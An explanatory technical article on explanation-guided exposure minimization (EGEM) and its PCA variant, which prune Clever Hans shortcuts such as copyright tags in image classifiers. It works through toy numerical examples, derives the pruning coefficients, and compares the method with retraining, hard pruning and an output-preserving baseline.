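# Preemptive pruning of Clever Hans strategies using user-approved explanations

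## How can a model pass inspection and still rely on a shortcut?

A Clever Hans strategy, or shortcut, is a decision rule that gives right answers on familiar data by using a cue unrelated to the task. A classifier (a program that sorts inputs such as photographs into categories) can learn such a rule during training, score well on every test its makers run, and then fail when the cue disappears or turns up somewhere new. In *Preemptively pruning Clever-Hans strategies in deep neural networks*, Linhardt, Müller and Montavon (2024) proposed explanation-guided exposure minimization (EGEM), a technique for weakening these rules inside a trained neural network when nobody knows what the cue is.

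Clever Hans strategies are named after a horse that drew crowds in Germany in the early 1900s by tapping out the answers to sums with a hoof. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that Hans was watching the questioner rather than calculating. The questioner's posture and face relaxed at the right number of taps. Hans got 89 percent of answers right when he could see the questioner and 6 percent when he could not.

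### The horse classifier and the copyright tag

In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) studied a classifier trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of 9,963 photographs with labels such as "car" and "horse". Its test accuracy matched that of the best systems of the time, but it had learned to rely on a line of text naming the photograph's source. This tag was in a corner of about a fifth of the horse photographs and appeared only in horse photographs. When the researchers cut it out of those photographs, the evidence for "horse" dropped sharply. When they pasted it onto a picture of a Ferrari, the classifier's answer changed from "car" to "horse".

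That classifier was an older kind of image model, not a neural network. Linhardt and colleagues extend the example to neural networks, using a horse classifier that responds to a copyright tag as their running example. Researchers call the tag the artifact, meaning the concrete spurious cue, while the shortcut is the rule that an image with the tag shows a horse.

The 2024 survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* formally defines a spurious correlation as one between the label and any feature that is not relevant to solving the task in the intended way. A model uses a shortcut when it bases its decisions on such a correlation. Whether a correlation is spurious therefore depends on the task, so the pixels of a horse photograph alone cannot show that a model should ignore the tag. The survey gives the example of a classifier that separates waterbirds from landbirds.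 The watery background is spurious if the aim is to recognise the bird, but relevant if the aim is to recognise the habitat.

Training adjusts a classifier until its labels come out right, but a label carries no information about which part of the picture should have produced it. The tag looks much the same in every photograph, whereas horses vary in colour, pose and distance. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) describes this as simplicity bias, meaning that when several cues predict the label, networks tend to rely on the one that is easiest to fit. Its medical examples include a pneumonia detector for chest X-rays that relied on markers specific to each hospital, because some hospitals had more pneumonia patients than others. Shortcuts also occur in audio. *All I Hear is Noise* (2026), a study of clinical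 speech recordings, cites a finding by Liu and colleagues that a classifier could detect Alzheimer's disease with nearly 100 percent accuracy on one standard collection using only the silent parts of the recordings.

### What happens inside the network

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. Its basic unit is the neuron, which 3Blue1Brown's introductory lesson *But what is a Neural Network?* defines as "a thing that holds a number". That number is the neuron's activation. Neurons are arranged in layers. The lesson's example network, which recognises handwritten digits, has an input layer of 784 neurons, one for the brightness of each pixel, then two layers of 16 neurons each, and an output layer of ten neurons, one for each digit.

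To get a neuron's activation, the computer multiplies each activation in the previous layer by a number called a weight and adds up the results, usually along with a constant. It then applies a function to the sum. In many modern networks this function replaces negative values with zero, so a neuron often has an activation of exactly zero when its pattern is missing from the input. Training means finding good values for the weights and constants. The small digit network has 13,002 of them.

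Networks for photographs mostly use convolutional layers, which slide a small grid of weights across the whole image. The activations that one grid produces form a channel. The textbook chapter *Multiple Input and Multiple Output Channels*, from Dive into Deep Learning, suggests thinking of each channel as responding to a different set of features, but warns that a feature such as an edge may correspond to a combination of channels rather than a single one.

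An invented example with round numbers shows how a shortcut sits in this machinery. Suppose the last layer before the output has just two neurons. One responds to the shape of a horse and the other to the copyright tag. The horse score is

score = 1 × (shape activation) + 1.5 × (tag activation),

and the classifier answers "horse" whenever the score is above 1, and "car" otherwise.

| Photograph | Shape activation | Tag activation | Score | Answer |
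|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse, no tag | 2 | 0 | 2 | horse |
| Horse with tag | 2 | 2 | 5 | horse |
| Car, no tag | 0 | 0 | 0 | car |
| Car with tag | 0 | 2 | 3 | horse |

Only the tagged car goes wrong. Someone who never meets a tagged car will never see a mistake.

### What an explanation shows

Accuracy measures how often a model's answers are right. An explanation, or attribution, is a set of scores for how much each input feature or neuron contributed to one prediction. Lapuschkin and colleagues used layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output back through the network, layer by layer, and divides it among the pixels so that their scores add up to the output. The scores can be laid over the photograph as colours to form a heatmap, in which the bright areas are those that contributed most to the answer.

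The attribution in the two-neuron example is easy to work out because the score is a sum. For the tagged horse, the shape contributes 2 and the tag contributes 3, so the heatmap would be brightest over the text in the corner, and a user who saw it would object. The real case came to light in much the same way. Lapuschkin and colleagues found that the faulty classifier's heatmaps concentrated on the corner with the tag, while those of a neural network with comparable accuracy concentrated on the horse and rider.

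For the horse without a tag, the shape contributes 2 and the tag contributes 1.5 × 0 = 0, so the heatmap lies entirely on the horse. Linhardt and colleagues' method depends on the difference between contribution and exposure. A contribution is specific to one prediction on one input, while exposure is how strongly the model's output would respond to a feature, whether or not the data at hand contain it. The classifier is heavily exposed to the tag even when the tag is absent, because its weight on the tag is still 1.5.

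### Clean and poisoned accuracy

Linhardt and colleagues measure the damage a shortcut does by testing a classifier twice on the same items. Clean accuracy is its accuracy on test data without the artifact. Poisoned accuracy is its accuracy after they add the artifact to every test item of every class, so that the artifact no longer carries any information about the label. The two sets are otherwise identical, so the artifact causes any gap between the scores, occasionally by covering up something useful in the picture.

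On a test of 50 horses and 50 cars like those in the table, the invented classifier has a clean accuracy of 100 percent and a poisoned accuracy of 50 percent, because it classifies every tagged car as a horse. Real data would rarely have a tag on every photograph. If only a share of the photographs had one, spread evenly over the classes, the expected accuracy would fall linearly from 100 to 50 percent as that share grew. Tagging everything except the horses would be a harsher test than full poisoning, because the shortcut helps on horses.

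Researchers can measure poisoned accuracy because they chose an artifact they already knew about or planted one. An ordinary user doesn't know what the artifact is, so they can't take this measurement.

### The setting

Linhardt and colleagues are concerned with a user in the following position.

- The user did not train the model but got it from a third party.
- The user has no access to the data on which the third party trained it.
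- The user does have a small dataset for the task, and the artifact does not occur in it.
- On that dataset the user agrees with the model's predictions and also with the explanations for them.

The approved data are the data that meet the last two conditions. In the horse example, they might be a few hundred photographs that a riding school took itself, all correctly classified, with no copyright tags and with heatmaps that fall on the horse.

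Many developers now build on foundation models, large networks that someone else has trained on very large datasets for general use. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) show that these models can contain shortcuts. They took PubMedCLIP, a foundation model for medical images, and trained a small classifier on top of it to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Its accuracy, averaged over the two classes, was 88.6 percent, but it differed greatly between the two sources of the X-rays. The classifier got every image from one source right. On the more varied source its accuracy was 75.2 percent, and it raised a false alarm on 40 percent of the images from patients without COVID-19. The researchers traced the problem to the foundation model, which treated X-rays of COVID patients as similar because of text printed on them. Any other classifier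 built on the same model could inherit that weakness.

It is also plausible that the user's own data lack the artifact, since artifacts often come from how one party collected its data. BIFOLD, the Berlin institute behind the research, gives an example in its *Publication Highlight* of an animal classifier that has learned to associate beaches with seals and so mistakes a cow on the sand for a seal. A user with no beach photographs would never see this association. The absence of the artifact is still an assumption, though, and a user who does not know what the artifact is cannot simply look through the data for it.

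### Why both checks come out fine

Measuring accuracy on held-out data can miss a shortcut. If the third party tested its model this way, the held-out photographs came from the same collection as the training photographs and contained the same tags, so the shortcut gives right answers on them too. Delzer and Bender point out that validation and test data often share the spurious correlations of the training data, which makes the usual accuracy figure overestimate how well a model will do elsewhere.

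If the user runs the test again on the riding school's photographs, the accuracy is high for a different reason, because the tag neuron stays at zero and the prediction depends only on the shape neuron. A real classifier can contain both a sound rule and a shortcut. When Lapuschkin and colleagues grouped the heatmaps of their horse classifier by similarity, they found four distinct strategies. One picked out a horse and rider, and another picked out wooden hurdles and similar surroundings. The remaining two detected tags, one in upright photographs and the other in wide ones, so they would find nothing in untagged photographs.

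The heatmaps do not help either. A second classifier could be identical to the one in the table except that its tag weight is 0 instead of 1.5, so it has no shortcut. The two classifiers would give the same score and the same heatmap on every photograph without a tag, so a user could not tell them apart using untagged photographs, however many they examined or however carefully. Real users are not perfectly careful either. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) found in a study with 200 participants that explanations did not help people detect a cue nobody had warned them about.

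A model that relies on a shortcut can fail after deployment because of a small change to its input. Kauffmann and colleagues tested a simple detector of manufacturing defects that relied on very fine detail in the images. When they switched to a resizing method that smooths such detail away, the share of defects the detector missed rose from 4 to 26 percent, even though the picture quality had, if anything, improved.

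### Turning down what nobody has approved

Inspection cannot find the tag neuron, but it does show which parts of the network produce the behaviour the user has approved. EGEM keeps those parts and turns down the rest. In BIFOLD's plain-language account, the procedure runs the approved data through the network, records how active each neuron is, and then gives each neuron a permanent factor between 0 and 1. Highly active neurons get a factor close to 1 and hardly change, while neurons with little activity get a factor close to 0. In the two-neuron example, the shape neuron keeps its influence and the tag neuron, which is inactive on all the approved photographs, loses it. The score of the tagged car falls from 3 to about 0, and the answer goes back to "car". The user never has to learn that there was a tag. However, the rule depends only on activity, so if no approved photograph contains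 a foal, it will suppress a neuron that detects foals as strongly as the tag neuron.

Most work on shortcuts removes a flaw after someone has noticed it, for instance in a heatmap. Anders, Weber and colleagues do this by inserting extra layers that block a Clever Hans feature once they have identified it. With only untagged photographs, there is no feature to identify, so Linhardt and colleagues treat such corrections, in their setting, as equivalent to leaving the model unchanged.

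## How do approved explanations become a pruning rule?

EGEM's factors, which lie between 0 and 1, are the solution to an optimization problem. The general form of the problem is too hard to solve in practice, so Linhardt and colleagues simplify it, losing some accuracy with each simplification, until the solution can be written in one line.

### Matching explanations while reducing exposure

Take two copies of the same network. The original has parameters θ_old, meaning all its weights and constants. The refined copy has parameters θ, which are free to change. Write R(x, θ) for the list of attribution scores that explain the network's prediction on an input x. Linhardt and colleagues look for the θ that minimizes

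E[ ‖R(x, θ) − R(x, θ_old)‖² + Ω_x(θ) ],

where E is the average over the approved data.

The first term is the squared difference between the new explanation and the old one, summed over all the scores. The second, Ω_x(θ), measures how exposed the model is to changes in the input, either generally or in a neighbourhood of x. That neighbourhood has to be wide enough to include the inputs the model will receive after deployment, such as photographs with tags.

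Leaving the network unchanged would be best for the first term, and setting every weight to zero would be best for the second. In the horse example, the first term discourages reducing the weight on the shape neuron, because that would change the explanation of every approved horse. The tag neuron contributes 0 to every approved explanation whatever its weight, so the second term can reduce that weight without affecting the first term.

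Nobody can minimize this expression directly for a network of realistic size. An explanation depends on every weight through many layers of functions that switch on and off, so a search for the minimum can easily get stuck at a poor solution. Each step of the search would also have to recompute the explanations and Ω, each of which can take several runs of the network. Linhardt and colleagues therefore adjust one layer of weights at a time, holding everything else fixed, and use only attribution methods whose scores have a particular form.

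### A form that three attribution methods share

Let a_i be the activation of neuron i in one layer, and w_ij the weight that connects it to neuron j in the next layer. Neuron j computes z_j = Σ_i a_i w_ij + b_j, where b_j is its bias term. Let y be the output to explain, such as the horse score.

The derivation needs the score of neuron i to split into parts, one for each neuron j that it feeds, so that R_i = Σ_j R_ij. Each part must have the form

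R_ij = a_i ρ(w_ij) d_j.

Here ρ is an increasing function with ρ(0) = 0, often ρ(w) = w. The factor d_j summarizes the layers above neuron j and measures how much the neuron's input matters to the output.

Gradient × Input multiplies each activation a_i by ∂y/∂a_i, the rate at which y changes with a_i, so R_i = a_i ∂y/∂a_i. Since a_i affects y only through the sums z_j, the chain rule gives ∂y/∂a_i = Σ_j w_ij ∂y/∂z_j. The part of R_i that passes through z_j is therefore a_i w_ij ∂y/∂z_j, which has the required form.

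*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced Integrated Gradients, which averages the derivative over a straight path from a neutral baseline, such as a black image, to the actual input. Linhardt and colleagues apply this inside the network, where the path runs from all-zero activations to the actual activations. The factors a_i and w_ij can again be taken out of the average, so d_j is the average of ∂y/∂z_j along the path.

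In layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, the share of neuron j's score R_j that goes to neuron i is

R_ij = a_i ρ(w_ij) / (Σ_i′ a_i′ ρ(w_i′j) + ε) × R_j.

The sum in the denominator runs over all the neurons that feed j, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. Some versions of LRP give positive weights extra emphasis, set by γ.

| Method | ρ(w_ij) | d_j |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × Input | w_ij | ∂y/∂z_j |
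| Integrated Gradients | w_ij | average of ∂y/∂z_j along the path |
| LRP | w_ij + γ max(0, w_ij) | R_j / (Σ_i′ a_i′ ρ(w_i′j) + ε) |

In the two-neuron classifier, the only neuron above is the horse score, so d_j is 1 for all three methods (taking γ and ε as zero). For the tagged horse, the formula gives 2 × 1 × 1 = 2 for the shape and 2 × 1.5 × 1 = 3 for the tag, the same contributions as before.

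The methods also agree in some deep networks. In *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) proved that a common version of LRP gives exactly the same scores as Gradient × Input when every neuron uses ReLU, the function that replaces negative values with zero. But attribution methods often disagree. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. The three methods in the table all use the same a_i, so any disagreement about a given layer has to come from ρ or d_j.

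Strictly, d_j depends on the weights that the procedure changes. In a ReLU network, it can drop to zero when the sum z_j, which includes w_ij, turns negative. Linhardt and colleagues treat d_j as a constant, which is reasonable for small changes, but cutting a weight to nearly zero is not always a small change.

### Solving for one weight

With explanations in this form, the problem for one layer is to choose the weights w_ij that minimize

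Σ_ij E[ (a_i ρ(w_ij) d_j − a_i ρ(w_ij(old)) d_j)² + λ (ρ(w_ij) d_j)² ].

The first squared term measures how far the new contribution is from the old one. The second is the exposure penalty, weighted by λ. It penalizes ρ(w_ij) d_j, which is the contribution without the activation a_i, so a weight incurs the full penalty even when its input neuron is inactive.

Each weight appears in only one term of the sum, so it is possible to solve for each of them separately. Write r for ρ(w_ij) and r_old for ρ(w_ij(old)). These are the same for every photograph, so they come out of the average, and the term becomes

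E[a_i² d_j²] (r − r_old)² + λ E[d_j²] r².

As a function of r this is a parabola with a single lowest point, where its slope is zero:

2 E[a_i² d_j²] (r − r_old) + 2 λ E[d_j²] r = 0.

Collecting the terms in r gives

r = E[a_i² d_j²] / (E[a_i² d_j²] + λ E[d_j²]) × r_old.

The last step is to get from r back to the weight. For Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients, r is the weight. For LRP, ρ multiplies positive weights by 1 + γ and leaves negative ones alone, so shrinking a weight by some factor shrinks ρ by the same factor. (This would fail for a function such as the cube.) In all three cases the solution is

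w_ij = E[a_i² d_j²] / (E[a_i² d_j²] + λ E[d_j²]) × w_ij(old).

Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by E[d_j²] gives M / (M + λ), where M is the average of a_i², weighting each photograph by d_j². So M measures how active neuron i was on the photographs where neuron j mattered. If neuron j mattered on none of the photographs, the original fraction is 0/0 and the approved data do not constrain the weight.

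### Replacing the weighted average with a plain one

Linhardt and colleagues then assume that a_i and d_j are statistically independent, so that knowing one says nothing about the other. The average of the product a_i² d_j² then equals E[a_i²] × E[d_j²], the factor E[d_j²] cancels, and what remains is the pruning coefficient

c_i = E[a_i²] / (E[a_i²] + λ).

A plain average of a_i² has replaced the weighted average M. The coefficient no longer depends on j, so all the weights leaving neuron i shrink by the same factor, c_i. Multiplying the activation a_i by c_i instead has the same effect, and EGEM does this by inserting an extra layer. Because the coefficients depend only on activations, the choice between the three attribution methods makes no difference. The rule no longer contains an explanation, which bears on what the user's approval contributes.

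Two invented cases show how the assumption can cause errors. Suppose neuron i has an activation of 2 on half the approved photographs and 0 on the rest, so E[a_i²] is 2, and let λ be 0.1. The simplified rule gives 2 / 2.1 = 0.952 for all of the neuron's connections.

- If neuron j matters only on the photographs where neuron i is active, then M is 4 and the exact factor is 4 / 4.1 = 0.976. The simplified rule prunes slightly too hard.
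- If neuron j matters only on the photographs where neuron i is silent, then M is 0 and the exact factor is 0. The simplified rule keeps almost all of a connection that the exact rule would cut.

The second case is less serious than it looks. In a ReLU network, it typically arises when w_ij is strongly negative, so that neuron i switches neuron j off. Cutting that connection would let neuron j fire on photographs where it had been inactive, which could change predictions the user has approved. The exact rule misses this because it treats d_j as a constant, and the independence assumption happens to offset the error.

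Linhardt and colleagues do not report how much the two rules differ in real networks. The nearest evidence comes from research on faster training. In *Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature*, Martens and Grosse (2015) also replaced the average of a product of activations and derivatives with a product of averages. They called this "a major approximation" that would probably never be exact, but found it fairly accurate on a small digit classifier whose neurons use a smooth S-shaped function. According to their analysis, the error is small when activations and derivatives roughly follow a joint bell curve. ReLU neurons fit this condition less well because they output many exact zeros.

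Later papers differ on how serious a concern this is. *Learning Expressive Priors for Generalization and Uncertainty Estimation in Neural Networks* (2023) describes independence of this kind as usually not met in practice. *Towards Guided Descent* (2025) argues in effect that the training method needs only products of activations to be independent of products of derivatives, a weaker and more plausible condition. EGEM needs even less, because its simplified rule matches the exact one whenever a_i² and d_j² are uncorrelated, even if a_i and d_j are related in other ways.

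Linhardt and colleagues insert scaling layers at many depths, for example after every block of the image networks VGG-16 and ResNet50. The derivation treats each layer as if the others were unchanged, but the effects compound. Ignoring the constants, a signal that passes through three layers with coefficients of 0.5 is reduced to about an eighth of its strength.

### Channels in convolutional layers

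A convolutional layer applies the same weights at many positions in the image, so EGEM gives each channel a single coefficient. It sums the channel's activations over all positions, uses that total in place of a_i, and applies the resulting coefficient at every position.

The rule follows exactly from the objective only if the grid moves one position at a time and the image has no edges, because it is infinite or wraps around. Every weight in the grid then meets every position once, so the same averages hold for all the weights. In most convolutional layers in use, the rule is only approximate, because some weights miss some of the activations near a real edge or when the grid skips positions. *A Kronecker-factored approximate Fisher matrix for convolution layers* (2016), which extends Martens and Grosse's approximation to images, had to add assumptions about space to deal with a similar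 problem, for instance that activations have the same statistics everywhere in the image.

Because the rule sums a channel's activations over all positions, it favours channels that respond faintly over a wide area. Suppose each channel has 14 × 14 = 196 positions. If a channel's activation is 0.1 everywhere, the total is 19.6 and its square is about 384. If the activation is 2 at one position and 0 elsewhere, the total is 2 and its square is 4. With a λ of 4, the first channel would get a coefficient of 0.99 and the second 0.5, although the second might be the one that detects a horse's ear. EGEM also applies a single coefficient to the whole channel, so it can't turn off a text detector in the corner of the image, where the tag sits, and keep it on in the middle.

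### Three neurons

Suppose the layer before the horse score has three neurons, which respond to a horse's body, a rider and the copyright tag, and their weights are 1, 1 and 2. On the riding school's approved photographs, their mean squared activations are 4, 1 and 0.0001. With λ = 0.1, the coefficients are as follows.

| Neuron | Mean squared activation | Calculation | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
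| Body | 4 | 4 / 4.1 | 0.976 |
| Rider | 1 | 1 / 1.1 | 0.909 |
| Tag | 0.0001 | 0.0001 / 0.1001 | 0.001 |

After deployment, someone submits a photograph of a car with a tag, and the tag neuron has an activation of 10. It contributes 10 × 2 = 20 to the horse score in the original network, but only 10 × 0.001 × 2 = 0.02 in the refined network. If the classifier predicts "horse" when the horse score exceeds 1, as in the earlier example, the prediction changes from "horse" to "car".

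An ordinary photograph of a horse and rider activates the first two neurons at 2 and 1. It scored 3 before refinement and now scores 2 × 0.976 + 1 × 0.909 = 2.86. Refinement slightly reduces the contributions of the approved neurons too, because the coefficient reaches 1 only when λ is 0.

The objective shrinks the tag neuron's weight far more than the body neuron's. Taking d_j as 1, keeping the tag neuron's weight at 2 adds an exposure penalty of 0.1 × 2² = 0.4, while cutting it to almost nothing changes the approved explanations by only 0.0001 × 2² = 0.0004. For the body neuron, keeping the weight adds a penalty of 0.1, while cutting it to zero would change the approved explanations by 4.

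A neuron's coefficient is one half when its mean squared activation equals λ. At λ = 10, the same three neurons would get coefficients of 0.286, 0.091 and 0.00001, which would severely impair the classifier, so λ must be chosen carefully.

Squaring gives rare, strong activations a lot of weight. A neuron with an activation of 10 on one photograph out of 700 and zero on the rest has a mean squared activation of 100 / 700 = 0.143, so at λ = 0.1 it keeps 59 percent of its influence. One example can therefore be enough to save a useful neuron from pruning, but one tagged photograph that the user overlooked can also preserve a shortcut.

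### Soft and hard pruning

Most pruning is hard, meaning that it removes some parts of a network entirely and leaves the others unchanged. In *Pruning by Explaining*, Yeom, Seegerer and colleagues (2019) use LRP scores for hard pruning, to save memory and computing time. They compute how relevant each unit is to the network's predictions on some reference data, delete the least relevant units, and repeat until the network is as small as they want or its performance falls too far.

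EGEM's pruning is soft because it scales neurons down instead of deleting them. For the three neurons above, the difference is slight. Deleting the tag neuron would reduce its contribution to 0 instead of 0.02. The difference is larger for a neuron with an intermediate mean squared activation, say about 0.1. A hard rule with its threshold at 0.1 would keep the neuron whole at 0.11 and delete it at 0.09, so a few more photographs could change whether it is kept. EGEM gives coefficients of 0.52 and 0.47.

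The drawback of soft pruning is that it doesn't shrink the network, and it removes a neuron completely only if that neuron was inactive on all the approved data. A strong enough signal can still get through. The tag neuron in the example would have to fire at about 500 to push the score above 1 by itself.

Because LRP relevance includes d_j, Yeom and colleagues can delete a neuron that fires strongly but has little effect on the output, whereas EGEM would keep it. In this respect EGEM is closer to the hard-pruning method in *Fine-Pruning* (2018), a defence against backdoors, which are triggers that an attacker has planted in a network. That method deletes the neurons least active on clean data and then continues training on clean data.

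### Why the rule cannot learn a new shortcut

EGEM multiplies each weight in the original network by a number between 0 and 1. No weight can grow or change sign, and a weight of zero stays at zero. If the original network did not use the background of a picture to recognise horses, the refined network cannot start to do so by adding a new connection.

Retraining offers no such guarantee, because it can move weights in either direction to fit the approved data. Linhardt and colleagues warn that a user who retrains on a few hundred photographs may introduce new spurious correlations. Testing on held-back photographs may not reveal them, since those come from the same source. The riding school, for example, might have photographed all of its horses in the same sandy arena. Delzer and Bender add that scarce training data make it more likely that a single shortcut will dominate what a network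 learns.

Retraining can also leave the old shortcut in place. *Fine-Pruning* explains why this happens with backdoors. Neurons that respond to the trigger are inactive on clean data, so their gradients are close to zero and further training barely changes their weights. The same reasoning applies to the tag neuron.

Even a method that only tries to preserve the network's outputs can build a new shortcut. Linhardt and colleagues devised one for comparison, called response-guided exposure minimization (RGEM). It adjusts the weights of the last layer to minimize the average squared change in the output plus λ times the sum of the squared weights. The solution is

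w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Σ w_old,

where w and w_old are the lists of new and old weights, I is the identity matrix and Σ is the matrix of average products of activations, E[a_i a_k] for each pair of neurons i and k. If those averages are zero for every pair of different neurons, the formula reduces to EGEM's coefficients. The two methods part ways when neurons fire together.

Suppose half of the riding school's approved photographs show a horse in the arena and the other half show cars elsewhere. A horse neuron and a sand neuron both have an activation of 1 on the horse photographs and 0 on the others. The old weights are 3 for the horse neuron and 0 for the sand neuron. Only the sum of the two weights affects the output on these photographs, and for a given sum, the penalty on squared weights is smallest when they are equal. With λ = 0.1, RGEM sets both to 1.36. An empty arena now scores 1.36, and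 the classifier calls it a horse. EGEM preserves each neuron's contribution instead of the total, so the weights become 2.5 and 0.

EGEM's guarantee covers the network's weights, not all of its responses. A neuron with a negative weight counts as evidence against the answer, and pruning it removes that evidence. Suppose a network subtracts twice the activation of a horn detector from its horse score, and the approved data include no cattle. A cow that activates the body and horn neurons at 2 each scored 2 − 4 = −2 in the original network. After refinement it scores about 1.95, and the answer becomes "horse". Refinement has introduced this mistake without teaching the network anything new.

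## Why prune directions instead of single neurons?

EGEM gives each neuron one pruning coefficient, so it can separate a shortcut from a valid feature only if the two use different neurons. In the three-neuron example, the tag had its own neuron. If one neuron instead responds to both the horse's body and the tag, it is active on the approved photographs, so its coefficient is close to 1 and both keep their influence. Linhardt and colleagues acknowledge this limit and address it with a second version, PCA-EGEM, which scales combinations of neurons instead of individual ones.

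### Neurons that respond to several things

A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated things. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, gives the example of a neuron that fires for city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names. Nothing in training pushes a network to keep one neuron per concept. Each neuron in the next layer computes a weighted sum, so it can pick up a pattern across fifty neurons as easily as the activation of one. A second explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that a network may need to represent more features than it has neurons, so some features have to share neurons.

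Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, tested how well pruning works when skills share neurons. They trained small networks on two groups of parity puzzles, where the answer depends on whether certain input bits contain an odd or even number of ones. They measured how much removing each neuron changed the error on the group they wanted to keep, then deleted the neurons that mattered least. Even when they pruned as much as they could without losing the wanted skill, a little more training could often restore some of the unwanted one. The outcome depended heavily on the random starting point of training, and in some networks the two skills were separate enough for pruning to remove the unwanted one permanently.

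Michaud and colleagues deleted neurons and judged them by their effect on errors, whereas EGEM scales neurons based only on their activity. Their result is still evidence against any method that keeps or drops whole neurons according to their use on wanted data, because a neuron can be useful on that data and also carry something unwanted.

### The four steps of PCA-EGEM

The activations of a layer with two neurons can be plotted as a point in a plane, with one axis per neuron. Adding an artifact to a photograph moves the point in some direction. EGEM can shrink that movement only along the two neuron axes, while PCA-EGEM first rotates the axes to match the principal components of the activations.

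It finds the new axes by applying principal component analysis (PCA) to the activations on the approved data. PCA is a standard technique that identifies the direction in which a cloud of points varies most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to it, and so on. Linhardt and colleagues then insert a layer that processes each new input as follows, where **a** is the list of activations and **ā** is its average over the approved data.

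1. Centre the activations by subtracting the average, which gives **a** − **ā**.
2. Rotate to principal components. For component k, whose direction is the unit vector U_k, compute h_k = U_kᵀ(**a** − **ā**), the distance from the average in that direction.
3. Scale each h_k by c_k = E[h_k²] / (E[h_k²] + λ), where E is again the average over the approved data.
4. Rotate back and restore the average, so that the new activations are **ā** + Σ_k U_k c_k h_k.

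The coefficient has the same form as EGEM's, but because step 1 removes the average, E[h_k²] is the variance of the approved data in direction k. A direction in which the data hardly vary gets a coefficient near 0. If λ = 0, however, every direction in which they vary keeps its full strength.

Linhardt and colleagues expect the strategies the user has approved to show up in the components with the most variance, and unseen strategies to lie mostly outside them. The four steps don't guarantee that networks represent strategies this way.

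### A push across the approved data

Suppose a layer has two neurons that both respond to a horse's body. Half of the approved photographs show horses and half show cars, and both neurons have an activation of about 1.4 for a horse and 0.2 for a car. The mean squared activation of each neuron is (1.96 + 0.04) / 2 = 1. Because the neurons rise and fall together, their paired activations lie almost exactly along the direction (1, 1). Small differences between the neurons give a variance of 0.001 in the perpendicular direction (1, −1).

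The horse score is three times the first activation minus the second, and the classifier labels an image "horse" when the score is above 1. The copyright tag shifts the activations in the direction (1, −1), raising the first by 0.2 and lowering the second by 0.2. A tagged car has activations of 0.4 and 0, which give a score of 1.2, so the classifier labels it "horse".

With λ = 0.1, EGEM multiplies both neurons' activations by 1 / 1.1 = 0.909, and the score is still 1.09. A larger λ would still shrink the evidence from the tag and the horse by the same factor, because both neurons have the same coefficient.

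PCA-EGEM works from the average, which is (0.8, 0.8). Every approved photograph lies 0.6 above or below it on both neurons, so the variance along (1, 1) is 0.6² + 0.6² = 0.72 and the coefficient is 0.72 / 0.82 = 0.878. Along (1, −1) the coefficient is 0.001 / 0.101 = 0.0099. The tagged car is the average plus (−0.6, −0.6) for being a car and (0.2, −0.2) for the tag. After scaling it becomes

(0.8, 0.8) + 0.878 × (−0.6, −0.6) + 0.0099 × (0.2, −0.2) = (0.275, 0.271).

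Only about 1 percent of the push is left, and the answer goes back to "car".

| Photograph | Activations | Original score | EGEM | PCA-EGEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse, no tag | 1.4, 1.4 | 2.80 | 2.55 | 2.65 |
| Car, no tag | 0.2, 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.55 |
| Car with tag | 0.4, 0 | 1.20 | 1.09 | 0.55 |

### When the approved data use the same direction

The example works because the tag changes the activations in a direction at right angles to the approved data. If the tag raised both neurons equally, the change would be along (1, 1) and would affect the layers above in the same way as a more horse-like photograph. PCA-EGEM would keep 88 percent of that change, only slightly less than EGEM.

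A tag that raises only the first neuron is an intermediate case. Its push of (1, 0) is half of (1, 1) plus half of (1, −1). PCA-EGEM changes this push to (0.444, 0.434), so it adds 0.90 to the horse score instead of 3.

| Direction of the tag's push | Share of its effect on the score left by EGEM | Share left by PCA-EGEM |
|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) | 91% | 1% |
| (1, 0) | 91% | 30% |
| (1, 1) | 91% | 88% |

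Real networks probably contain all three cases. When Linhardt and colleagues pruned less strongly, PCA-EGEM left more of the shortcut in a classifier that tells cartons from packets, where the artifact is a watermark and a web address. They suspect that some approved images contain features similar to the artifact, and that these features activate the same dimensions and so protect those dimensions from pruning. Lettering on a real packet could be one such feature.

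Principal components are also at right angles to one another by construction, but the features of a crowded network need not be. Linhardt and colleagues suggest choosing directions by other criteria, such as statistical independence. They cite work by Chormai and colleagues that uses explanations to split activations into independent subspaces, though they have not tried their pruning rule in those subspaces.

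The size of the approved dataset matters more when pruning directions than when pruning neurons, because the activations of n photographs can vary in at most n − 1 directions. One test used VGG-16, whose first fully connected layers have 4,096 neurons each, with 1,400 approved photographs. At least 2,697 directions in each of these layers therefore have no variance across the photographs, and PCA-EGEM removes all of them at any λ above zero. This stops many unseen cues, but also any valid feature that doesn't vary in those photographs.

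### At the last layer, PCA-EGEM is almost RGEM

The comparison method, RGEM, preserves a model's outputs instead of its explanations, but at the last layer it is nearly the same as the explanation-preserving method.

RGEM looks for the weights w that minimize

E[(wᵀ**a** − w_oldᵀ**a**)²] + λ‖w‖².

With Σ again the matrix of average products of activations, the first term is (w − w_old)ᵀ Σ (w − w_old). The sum has its lowest point where its slope is zero, which gives Σ(w − w_old) + λw = 0. Collecting the terms in w gives (Σ + λI)w = Σw_old, and so

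w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Σ w_old.

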